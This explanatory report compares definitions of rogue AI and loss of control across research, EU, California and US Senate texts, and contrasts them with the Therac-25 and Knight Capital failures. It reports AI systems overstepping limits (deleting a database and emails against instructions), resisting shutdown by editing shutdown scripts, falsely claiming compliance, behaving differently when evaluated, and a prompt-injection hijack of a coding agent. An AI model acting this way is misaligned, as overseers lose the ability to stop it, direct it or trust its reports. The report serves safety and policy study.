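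Some people who use the word "rogue" might object that sorting incidents by cause misses the point. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) lists three incidents that occurred within three weeks. One agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta while she told it to stop, and a third, in China, diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns for a global halt to advanced AI development, calls these incidents a pattern.

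The label "rogue AI" describes a pattern of results. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to allow such agents at all, since any of the three causes can do serious damage, but someone who has to repair an agent also needs to know the cause. Krueger admits to having "no idea why" the Chinese agent mined cryptocurrency, and until somebody finds out, the event could be a case of malfunction, misuse or pursuit of a goal.

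### How two groups of experts divide the risks

Experts also group AI risks by cause, but their categories differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks such as the one on Taiwan. Malfunctions include both reliability problems and loss of control, which the report covers in separate sections. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, and can arise without a faulty system or a hostile person, as when automation puts people out of work.

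The report classes loss of control as a malfunction, which makes sense if "malfunction" means that a system acts in a way nobody intended, as distinct from malicious use. The label may still seem odd, because an AI system would need a great deal of competence to evade oversight and defeat attempts to stop it, as it does in the scenarios the report considers. The report separates these scenarios from everyday unreliability because they would require much greater capabilities than the systems it surveyed had. It also limits the section to cases in which AI systems actively undermine control. A slower kind of loss, in which people come to depend too heavily on AI, appears partly under systemic risks.

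Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, use four groups. They work at Google DeepMind, and their paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI that matches or exceeds very highly skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The groups apply to less capable systems as well:

- In misuse, a user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
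- In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, so that changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented the harm.

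Shah and colleagues chose these groups because each calls for a different kind of remedy. They would counter misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors through security, restricted access and monitoring. They would counter misalignment by improving human oversight during training, and by treating the finished system as an untrusted insider in case the training fails. For mistakes, they recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, automatic checks on the system's actions and gradual release. They expect these practices to make severe harm much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't create alone.

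This scheme depends largely on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly, although it sounds like a claim about a mind. They apply it to a model that has picked up an "instinctive" bias in training, a model that learned in training that some harmful action is good, and a model that makes no attempt to hide what it does. In practice, an investigator would probably look for signs that the system had the relevant information. If the bicycle company's agent had written in its chain of thought that real customers' records would disappear, and had gone ahead, that would count as evidence of misalignment.

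Neither group of experts discusses the bicycle company, but their definitions suggest where its troubles and some other cases would go.

| Case | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A mistyped setting sends a command to the live database | Malfunction (reliability) | Mistake, roughly |
| An agent deletes the database to pass a test and has the information that the data is real | Malfunction (reliability) | Misalignment |
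| An agent deletes the database to pass a test and has no such information | Malfunction (reliability) | Mistake |
| A model gives a confident false answer although it has the correct one | Malfunction (reliability) | Misalignment |
| Hackers use agents to attack Taiwan | Malicious use | Misuse |
| An AI system undermines human control and nobody can regain it | Malfunction (loss of control) | Misalignment |

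The schemes agree about people who set out to do harm but disagree about where malfunction ends and misalignment begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats misalignment as one of the things that make loss of control more likely, rather than as a separate group of risks. It classes both a serious loss of control and a chatbot's false answer as malfunctions, distinguished by how capable the system is and how hard it would be to regain control. Shah and colleagues separate malfunction from misalignment by what the system "knew", so two deletions that do the same damage can be classified differently.

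Other writers classify the causes differently. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) find that most discussions tie loss of control closely to misalignment, but argue that people can lose control in many other ways. They also point out that the AI company xAI has only two major categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control, which leaves no obvious place for a mistyped setting. An official who calls an incident a malfunction may therefore mean that it was minor, or only that nobody intended it.

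### Hijacked agents and other mixed cases

Shah and colleagues warn that their groups overlap and do not cover everything. A hijacked agent, like the one that obeyed the email about the flat tyre, is a good example. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a real case from January involving the coding assistant Cline. An attacker posted what looked like a performance report but contained an instruction for an AI agent. The attacker then exploited further weaknesses until malicious software went out to Cline's users in an official update.

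This was misuse because the attacker intended harm. It also involved a malfunction, since the attack worked only because the victims' own agent failed to do what they had set it up to do. A blog post quoted by Krebs on Security compares the agent to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that has authority from its owner and uses it on somebody else's behalf. A capable agent in this position might also pursue the attacker's goal persistently and find ways round obstacles, and then all three causes would be present.

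Hijacking does not fit neatly into either expert scheme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses it in the section on reliability, while noting that the section is otherwise about unintended failures, and returns to it under cyberattacks. Shah and colleagues define misuse as something a user does, but the user of a hijacked agent is usually its victim. Their own example of mixed causes starts instead with a misaligned AI system, which recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights out of the developer's computers. For cases like this, they suggest combining the remedies for each cause.

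That is sensible advice, but the remedies can work against each other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. If training makes an agent better at doing what its user wants, it also helps a user who wants to break into a government's computers. They think that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. To reduce the danger of people misusing aligned systems, they look to greater robustness, controls on what AI systems can do, and above all good governance. The bicycle company's rule that an employee must approve every deletion is a small control of this kind, and it would work against both an attacker's email and the agent's own shortcut.

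## How researchers and laws define rogue AI and loss of control

Even after investigators know what caused an incident, they have to decide whether to call it "rogue AI" or "loss of control". The choice can matter because a company may have to test for or report whatever a definition covers. A few researchers still use the word "rogue" but define it more precisely than the press does. Laws and official reports mostly use "loss of control", but they differ on how serious the loss must be and whether people can still recover from it.

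### Bengio's "potentially rogue AI"

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sets out his argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) as numbered definitions, hypotheses and claims. He calls an autonomous AI system potentially rogue if it "could behave in ways that would be catastrophically harmful" to a large fraction of humanity. The harm might extend to whole societies, the human species or the rest of life on Earth.

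The word "could" means that an AI might qualify before it had done anything wrong. An agent that could only erase one company's customer data would fall far short of the definition, though newspapers might well call it rogue. The definition doesn't require disobedience. An AI that killed millions of people on its owner's orders would qualify, because the criterion is harm to people in general.

The argument rests on two hypotheses. One is that brains are biological machines, so people could in principle build a machine with human-level intelligence. Anyone who rejects this has to believe either that intelligence needs a supernatural ingredient or that it depends on the particular material of the brain. The other hypothesis is that a computer able to learn as well as a human would generally overtake humans. It could copy itself onto other machines, pool what the copies learned, and read the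 internet far faster than any person. From these Bengio derives three claims:

1. People could build a superintelligent AI, one smarter than humans across the board, that sets and pursues its own goals. Those goals may only be steps towards a goal that a person gave it. Developers already train goal-directed systems with reinforcement learning, so all that is missing is the intelligence.
2. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming humanity. Bengio imagines telling an AI to fix climate change. It designs a virus that kills much of the population, because humans are the main obstacle and the instructions were unclear about what counted as harm.
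3. People could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles for building superintelligence, since nobody yet knows how to provide that guarantee.

All three claims are about what is possible, so a critic can accept the whole argument and still think a catastrophe very unlikely. Bengio concedes that harm might not follow and that people might never build such a system, but argues that even a slight misalignment could do great damage if the AI were much more powerful than humans. The second claim depends heavily on the definition, since almost any very powerful autonomous system "could" behave catastrophically if nothing guarantees that it won't.

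Bengio also describes several ways a rogue AI might come about. In the simplest, and the only one that involves malice, a person who wants to kill many people builds one on purpose. A company or an army might also build one by accident, by giving an AI more autonomy to beat a competitor. For instance, a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks might come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. An AI might also find a way to tamper with its own reward and then prioritise protecting that reward above everything else. This is called wireheading, after experiments in which an animal presses a lever for a jolt of pleasure and neglects to eat. Finally, competition could favour more autonomous and powerful systems through many small changes, without anyone deciding to build a dangerous one.

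### The Center for AI Safety's category

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, reserves the term "rogue AIs" for risks with an "internal cause", meaning that the trouble comes from within the AI system. The paper lists three other sources of catastrophic risk. Malicious use has an intentional cause, AI races have a structural cause, and organisational risks, such as poor safety practices at a company, have an accidental cause. Google DeepMind's later scheme is similar, but has misalignment in place of rogue AIs.

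The overview describes two mechanisms that might produce a rogue AI. In proxy gaming, a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want, as the CoastRunners boat did. In goal drift, the system's goals change over time. Either could lead to AIs "pursuing undesirable actions without regard for human wellbeing". The boat would not count as a rogue AI, because the category is for catastrophic risks and the boat's behavior affected only a video game.

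Goals matter more here than in Bengio's definition, because goals can drift only in a system that has them. The difference matters most when an AI obeys an owner who wants to kill people. If terrorists used AI to make a deadly pathogen, the overview would classify this as malicious use, but under Bengio's definition the same AI could be potentially rogue if it were autonomous and dangerous enough.

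### METR's "rogue deployment"

METR uses "rogue" to describe a situation rather than a type of machine. It defines a rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". An example would be an agent assigned to speed up a company's software that starts several copies of itself on spare chips, which keep running after the job is finished. If nobody knew about the copies or allowed them, this would be a rogue deployment even if they did no damage. The agents that attacked Taiwan's government would not fit the definition, because hackers had started them.

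METR's report on the subject, published in May 2026, assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought, and non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which non-public facts could be published, and then wrote the public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly and did not tie it to the release of a particular model, which is sensible because agents can do damage inside a company before any customer has used them.

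METR sorted its evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity.

An agent's means are the harmful actions it could take. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They did much worse on problems that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent might do. METR drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

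Motive concerns whether agents might attempt something harmful. METR collected incidents from the companies' published safety documents, private reports and its own tests, in which some agents had cheated. It rated the incidents for overreach (how far an agent knowingly exceeded its permitted limits) and deceptiveness (what the agent did to avoid detection). It found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete the task or appear to have done so. However, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. "Motive" here therefore mostly means a strong tendency to get a task done, with too little regard for the rules. This finding does not depend on experiments designed to make models misbehave, because METR gave them little weight.

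Opportunity is the chance that an attempt would succeed despite the company's safeguards. The most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, which people and monitoring programs could read. The companies' monitoring varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors, and METR judged that they would have been very hard for the models of the time to defeat.

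METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The finding concerns what agents could have started and is not evidence that they had started any rogue deployments.

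METR acknowledges that a company could have withdrawn from the exercise without the public ever knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says that its need for good working relationships with them influenced such decisions. The companies did not have the right to approve the final text, although some had that right for earlier METR evaluations.

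Most of these limits would tend to make the companies look better than they are, so the conclusion that small rogue deployments were plausible probably holds. The conclusion that robust ones were not feasible depends more on what the companies disclosed about their own safeguards, although METR stands by both conclusions.

### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

The fear of losing control to machines is much older than the term "loss of control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) traces the fear to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which the computing pioneer Alan Turing later cited. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reviewed 130 works on the future of AI and its dangers, and found that most did not use the term.

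Other industries used the term "loss of control" first, and with different meanings. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation it can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in the car industry to a vehicle turning off the driver's intended course. A pilot or driver may lose control for a few seconds and then recover. Some AI definitions require a loss much closer to permanent, so an engineer who knows the term from aviation could easily misunderstand them.

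The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition of the expert survey, defined loss of control as a scenario in which general-purpose AI ends up "outside of anyone's control" and people have "no clear path to regaining control". A stolen model that obeys the thief would not meet this definition, because somebody still controls it even though the developer does not. A runaway program that can only trade shares would not count either, because the definition covers only general-purpose AI.

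Stix and colleagues asked whether the definition's phrase "no clear path" included cases where regaining control was possible but extremely difficult and costly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), resolves this with new wording, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition now clearly covers an AI system that people could stop only by shutting down a country's internet.

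Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 wording because he takes it to limit the term to catastrophic and existential risks. However, the wording does not mention catastrophe. It sets a minimum for how hard it must be to regain control, but not for how much harm the AI does in the meantime. Difficulty and harm usually go together, but an AI could be nearly impossible to remove and still be fairly harmless.

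Both editions distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by disabling the software that monitors them. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to oversee meaningfully, or come to rely on them so heavily that human control weakens. An example of the passive form would be a government that let AI systems run its benefits office until none of its staff could explain or redo the decisions, even though the systems never resisted anyone.

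The 2025 edition divides the active form according to whether somebody designed or instructed the system to undermine control. It reports that researchers have focused mostly on cases in which nobody did. Deliberate cases still count as loss of control if nobody, including the person who released the system, can control it any longer. Bengio and colleagues suggest that people might deliberately cause a system to undermine control out of malice, because they think humans should have less control over AI, or because they have become attached to an AI system and want to free it from its restrictions.

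According to the 2026 edition, an active loss of control would require three conditions:

- **Capabilities.** The system must be able to undermine human control, for example by planning over long periods, evading oversight and continuing to run when people try to stop it.
- **Propensity.** It must also tend to use those abilities in harmful ways, usually because it is misaligned.
- **Environment.** People must have deployed it somewhere that gives it access and opportunity, such as a cloud computing service where it can start new machines.

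These correspond closely to METR's means, motive and opportunity. But METR was asking about agents that a company could still have shut down if it had tried, while Bengio and colleagues were concerned with systems that nobody could easily stop.

### The European Code, California's law and a proposal in the US Senate

The European Union's definition has a much lower threshold. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which defines loss of control as the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. Companies that follow it must assess and reduce four specified risks, including loss of control.

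Because the definition uses "or", read literally it is met if people can switch a model off at once but can't reliably direct it. It does not require the loss to last or to cause any particular amount of harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the rest of the wording, which lists possible sources of the risk, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and "power-seeking behaviour". The Code states only that the risks "may" come from these, so the list gives examples.

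The documents' purposes probably explain more of the difference between the two definitions than any lack of contact between the experts, since Bengio chaired both the International AI Safety Report and one of the working groups behind the Code. The report's section on loss of control is about extreme scenarios, while the Code tells companies what to look for in advance, because waiting until control is impossible to regain would be too late.

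California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law made California the first state with a statute specifically on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models). The law uses the term "loss of control" without defining it, and addresses the idea in two places.

California requires frontier AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists loss of control among these incidents, along with others such as harmful theft of a model's weights. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate provision, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test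 designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The other is the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a much higher minimum for harm. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, a single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* includes evading the control of the developer or user in its list of the dangerous abilities this covers. Large developers have to plan for a model that might escape control and cause harm on that scale, but they have to report an escape even if it injures only one person.

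*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), by the RAND Corporation's European researchers, defines loss of control as situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and "potentially catastrophic" consequences. A near miss could therefore count, which suits people who want to respond before the worst happens. The definition does not require the failure to be permanent, or specify what counts as adequate constraint. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a clear, shared definition, and note that no clear threshold exists for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

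The broadest official definition of loss of control comes from a bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. As quoted by Stix and colleagues, it covers an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, goes beyond its intended scope, subverts attempts to shut it down, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". It is unclear whether the condition of harm to humanity applies to every item or only to the last. If it applies only to the last, a chatbot that ignores an instruction to answer in French would count as a loss of control.

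On that reading, the bill is at least as broad as the security company Netwrix's definition of "rogue AI", which covers any system operating outside its intended scope. Technical or legal terms therefore don't always have narrow meanings. "Loss of control" in a bill may cover the same small breaches as "rogue" in a headline, but in an expert report it may refer to something that has never happened.

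### Goals, consciousness and malice

None of these definitions requires an AI system to be conscious or to wish anybody harm. Bengio and colleagues say that their definitions of capabilities such as deception make no assumptions about whether AI systems have experiences. They define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. A system can meet this definition if its reports repeatedly lead readers to the wrong conclusion, but not if a single mistake misleads one reader.

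Gruetzemacher divides costly but recoverable losses of control into accidental and adversarial ones, and describes the adversarial kind as an AI that "intentionally seeks to undermine human control". For his purposes, the important thing is that the system adapts to whatever people do to stop it, much as a chess program adapts to its opponent's moves. Responders need to know this because an adaptive system may get around a fixed safeguard, but they don't need to know whether it has human-like motives such as resentment.

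His accidental losses of control can happen without such an opponent. They include cases where networks of AI systems interact too quickly for people to intervene, and cases where societies have become too dependent on AI to switch it off. Bengio and colleagues leave most dependence of this kind out of their section on loss of control, so two works that share a definition can still apply it to different cases.

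Most of the definitions require neither consciousness nor goals, although goals matter more. An AI system could escape human control by pursuing a goal in the behavioural sense, and Bengio thinks the most likely rogue AIs are goal-driven. Stix and colleagues also describe loss of control through "pure malfunctions", failures that don't involve misalignment. They argue that such failures might happen even if researchers solved alignment completely. For example, a fault could cause an AI system running a power grid to do catastrophic damage, and people might struggle to stop the system because so much depended on it.

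Researchers also disagree about how intelligent the system would have to be. Stix and colleagues found that some works link loss of control to AI that is smarter than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine". Russell's wording is safer because a program doesn't have to be intelligent to be hard to remove. A computer virus can be very hard to eradicate, and an AI agent might need only a few abilities, such as copying itself and breaking into badly protected computers, to become equally hard to remove.

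### Where the definitions disagree about the same event

The table sets out what each definition requires. "Not stated" means that the wording leaves the matter open.

| Definition | What must happen | Whose control or permission | Minimum harm | How lasting | Must it have a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio: potentially rogue AI | An autonomous AI could act catastrophically | Not stated | Possible catastrophe for much of humanity | Not stated | No, though most likely |
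| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*: rogue AIs | An AI causes trouble for internal reasons | Not stated | Catastrophic risk | Not stated | In effect, yes |
| METR: rogue deployment | Agents run without human knowledge or permission | Humans' | None | Any length | No |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | AI systems operate outside control | Anyone's | None stated | No clear path to regaining control | No |
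| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI systems operate outside control | Anyone's | None stated | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| EU Code of Practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Humans' | None in the wording | Any length | No |
| California's SB 53: reportable loss of control | The law does not define it | Not stated | Death or bodily injury | Any length | No |
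| Somani and colleagues | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI | Human overseers' | Potentially catastrophic | Any length | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | An AI breaks a rule, exceeds its scope or resists shutdown, among other things | Designers' or operators' | Unclear | Any length | No |

Stix and colleagues apply the definitions of loss of control in the EU Code and the 2025 International AI Safety Report to what appears to be the Replit case, in which a coding agent deleted a live database against instructions. The user arguably could not "reliably direct" the agent, so the event would be a loss of control under the Code's wording. It clearly would not be one under the report's definition, because regaining control was simple. They reach the same two conclusions about an AI system that cheats to get a high score on a test.

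The Code's context counts against this reading, though it is fair if one takes the sentence alone. The Code lists loss of control as a "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for dangers with a large impact across the EU. One company's lost database would hardly qualify. A regulator would probably treat it as a warning sign, and take more interest if the same model were deleting databases across Europe.

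An event can count as loss of control under SB 53 but not under the International AI Safety Report, or the reverse. Suppose a hospital uses an agent, built on one of the most advanced models, to adjust the pumps that deliver patients' medicine. The agent ignores a nurse's commands for four minutes, a patient dies, and a technician disconnects it. California could well treat this as a reportable loss of control, although lawyers might argue about the term, which the law does not define. The event would not meet the report's definition, because disconnecting the agent restored control within minutes.

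Suppose another agent copies itself onto thousands of computers in 30 countries. It uses a little of their processing power and injures nobody, but removing it would mean shutting down much of the internet for a week. Under the 2026 report this is a loss of control, because regaining control would be extremely costly. It is also a rogue deployment in METR's sense, and far more robust than METR thought possible in early 2026. Whether the agent is potentially rogue in Bengio's sense depends on what else it could do. But it would not be a reportable loss of control under SB 53 until someone was hurt. California's emergency office might therefore receive a report about the hospital pump but not the copies, unless the agent had deceived its developer while escaping.

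## How loss of control is told apart from ordinary software failure

An ordinary programming mistake in a drug pump can also kill a patient, with no AI agent involved. Engineers have investigated software accidents for decades. Two well-documented cases, a radiation machine and a share-trading system, show what these failures look like and how hard they can be to stop.

### The Therac-25 and Knight Capital

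The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Hospitals had only eleven of them, but *Medical Devices*, by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson, describes how they massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine could treat shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. Producing X-rays took a beam current about 100 times as strong, which was safe only if a rotating turntable had moved a target and a filter into the beam's path. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits to guard against mistakes. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left more of this protection to software.

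In March 1986, an operator of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and quickly corrected it. According to Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), one part of the program had already finished reading the prescription and kept the beam settings for X-rays, while another part registered the correction and set the turntable for electrons. The program apparently never checked whether the two matched. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first overdose, the same error overdosed a second patient in Tyler, who died within a month.

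AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the first Tyler accident, could not reproduce the error, and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. After the second accident, the operator and the hospital's physicist repeated her keystrokes until the error came back. They found that it appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, and with practice the physicist could produce it at will. Although the fault was hard to find, it did not change in response to the search.

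Leveson concludes that fixing each software flaw as it was found did not make the Therac-25 safe. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, modified the machines and told customers that they were now at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed. The accidents ended with a recall in 1987, which led to extensive design changes, including hardware safeguards against software errors. The Therac-20 had such safeguards. It contained the same software error that killed the patients in Tyler, but its protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error only blew fuses.

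Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of unwanted trading on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the cause. A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges, but missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Knight had also moved the counter that the old function relied on to stop when an order was complete, so the eighth server kept buying and selling shares for orders it had already filled. The system made over 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares while processing 212 customer orders.

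One attempted repair made things worse. Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began running the old function too. The orders multiplied because staff had misdiagnosed the fault, though someone watching might have thought the system was resisting the repair. Knight also had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally.

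In both cases the fault stayed the same while people tried to correct it. Once they understood it, they could predict when it would occur and build a safeguard that would keep working. But nobody at Knight had effective control of the trading system for 45 minutes, so being temporarily unable to stop a machine is not enough to distinguish loss of control from an ordinary failure.

### Accidents in which every part works

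*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives good reasons to reject another possible distinction, that something breaks in an ordinary failure, whereas an AI system that escapes control is working too well. In engineering, a part fails when it does not perform its intended function, which its requirements define. A driver who brakes too late may hit the car in front, but the brakes have not failed if they slowed the car as well as their makers designed them to.

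A whole system can fail in the same way. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs during descent, the movement produced a brief false signal of a kind engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines, so the craft crashed. The legs and the software each worked as designed, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident and thinks such accidents are becoming more common as designs grow more complex.

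Leveson also separates a system's requirements from the constraints on how it may meet them. A chemical plant is required to make chemicals, under the constraint that it must not poison its neighbours. A plant that produces chemicals without interruption while leaking toxins is reliable but unsafe. Similarly, the bicycle company's agent met its requirement to pass a test by deleting a database, which violated an unwritten constraint.

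A broken rule, like a broken part, is an unreliable sign that control has been lost. Leveson notes that some human operators have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that turned out to be unsafe, while others have caused accidents by following their instructions. An AI agent that departs from an instruction may be doing something dangerous, harmless or even welcome to its user.

Some writers see loss of control as a continuation of this history. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, calls it "an established engineering challenge" and cites accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medicine in which complex systems exceeded their operators' ability to intervene. The comparison is useful for prevention, since a limit on what an AI agent can do works much like the protective circuits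 in the Therac-20. But an AI agent may respond to a safeguard by trying something else, whereas the lander's software did not look for another way to shut down the engines, and the Therac-25 did not react to the physicist's tests. The people responsible for an agent therefore can't assume that a repair will keep working.

### Five questions to ask about an incident

The literature suggests five questions that help to tell the two kinds of event apart:

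1. Does the behaviour serve a consistent end? Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count the competent pursuit of an unintended objective as a warning sign.
2. Does the system change its means when something blocks it? Their list of warning signs also covers systems that find ways around constraints, and Gruetzemacher makes adaptation the mark of his adversarial kind of loss of control.
3. Does the system conceal what it is doing? Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat scheming and deception as separate warning signs.
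4. Does an ordinary stop or patch end the harm? This is close to what Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research call persistence, the difficulty of interrupting the harm.
5. Can anyone still direct the system? This comes from the definition of loss of control in the EU's Code of Practice.

Each of the five questions has a source, but none of these works combines them into a test for telling loss of control apart from software failure. That combination is this report's own, as is the following way of reading the answers. The first three questions cover how the system behaves and help to predict whether a repair will last. Whether anyone has lost control depends on the answers to the last two, which cover what people can still do.

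An experiment by the research group Palisade Research shows how the answers can differ. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the researchers gave models a series of tasks in a sandbox that was due to shut down before the models finished. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and continued working, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 initial trials. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it in every model.

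| Question | Therac-25 | Knight's trading system | Models in Palisade's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent end? | No | No, it repeated one step without checking the total | Yes, finishing the task |
| New means when blocked? | No | No | Yes, some altered the shutdown script |
| Concealment? | No, though it displayed a false dose | No, and automatic emails named the old function | Some claimed to have complied when they had not |
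| Does an ordinary stop or patch work? | A stop did, but patching single flaws did not make it safe | Yes in the end, though one attempted repair made it worse | The scripted stop often failed |
| Can anyone still direct it? | Yes, between treatments | Not effectively for 45 minutes | Yes, the researchers controlled the experiment |

Concealment is the hardest to establish, because a faulty machine can also give false information. In Tyler, the Therac-25 gave a patient an enormous overdose but displayed a dose of 6 units, when the operator had requested 202, because the radiation had overwhelmed its sensors. Leveson writes that the software "lied" to its operators, and the quotation marks are hers.

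One way to distinguish concealment from a bad sensor is to check whether the behaviour depends on being observed. The dose display on the Therac-25, for example, would have been wrong whether or not an inspector was in the room. By contrast, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite 2025 tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly less often when their chains of thought showed awareness of an evaluation than when they were unaware of one.

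### Apollo Research's three degrees

These questions help identify what kind of event has happened but don't measure how bad it is. Stix and colleagues try to measure this with a taxonomy of three degrees of severity. They based it on published stories and arguments about how AI might cause harm, because the definitions they reviewed differed so much.

Forty scenarios in the 130 works explained in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome and counted as loss of control. To count, a scenario had to reasonably fit at least one of four definitions, in the EU Code, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the 2025 International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. Only 12 of the 40 described the outcome concretely enough for an estimate of its economic cost. Of these 12, four ended in human extinction and two in engineered pandemics. Two others involved damage to critical infrastructure,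 and one each involved war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

Stix and colleagues plotted the 12 on a graph of severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm it has already set in motion. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes halfway through its fall. Persistence doesn't include recovery, which would be standing the fallen dominoes up again.

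Money stands in for both quantities. Half the costs came from existing estimates of the same or similar disasters, and the other half from the researchers' own rough calculations. A formula turns each cost into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Human extinction, at a cost of $550 trillion, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points, so a small difference in score can represent a large difference in cost. A loss the size of Knight's would score about 59, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, would score 71.

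The taxonomy divides this range into three degrees.

| Degree | What it covers | Number of the 12 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction | 4 |

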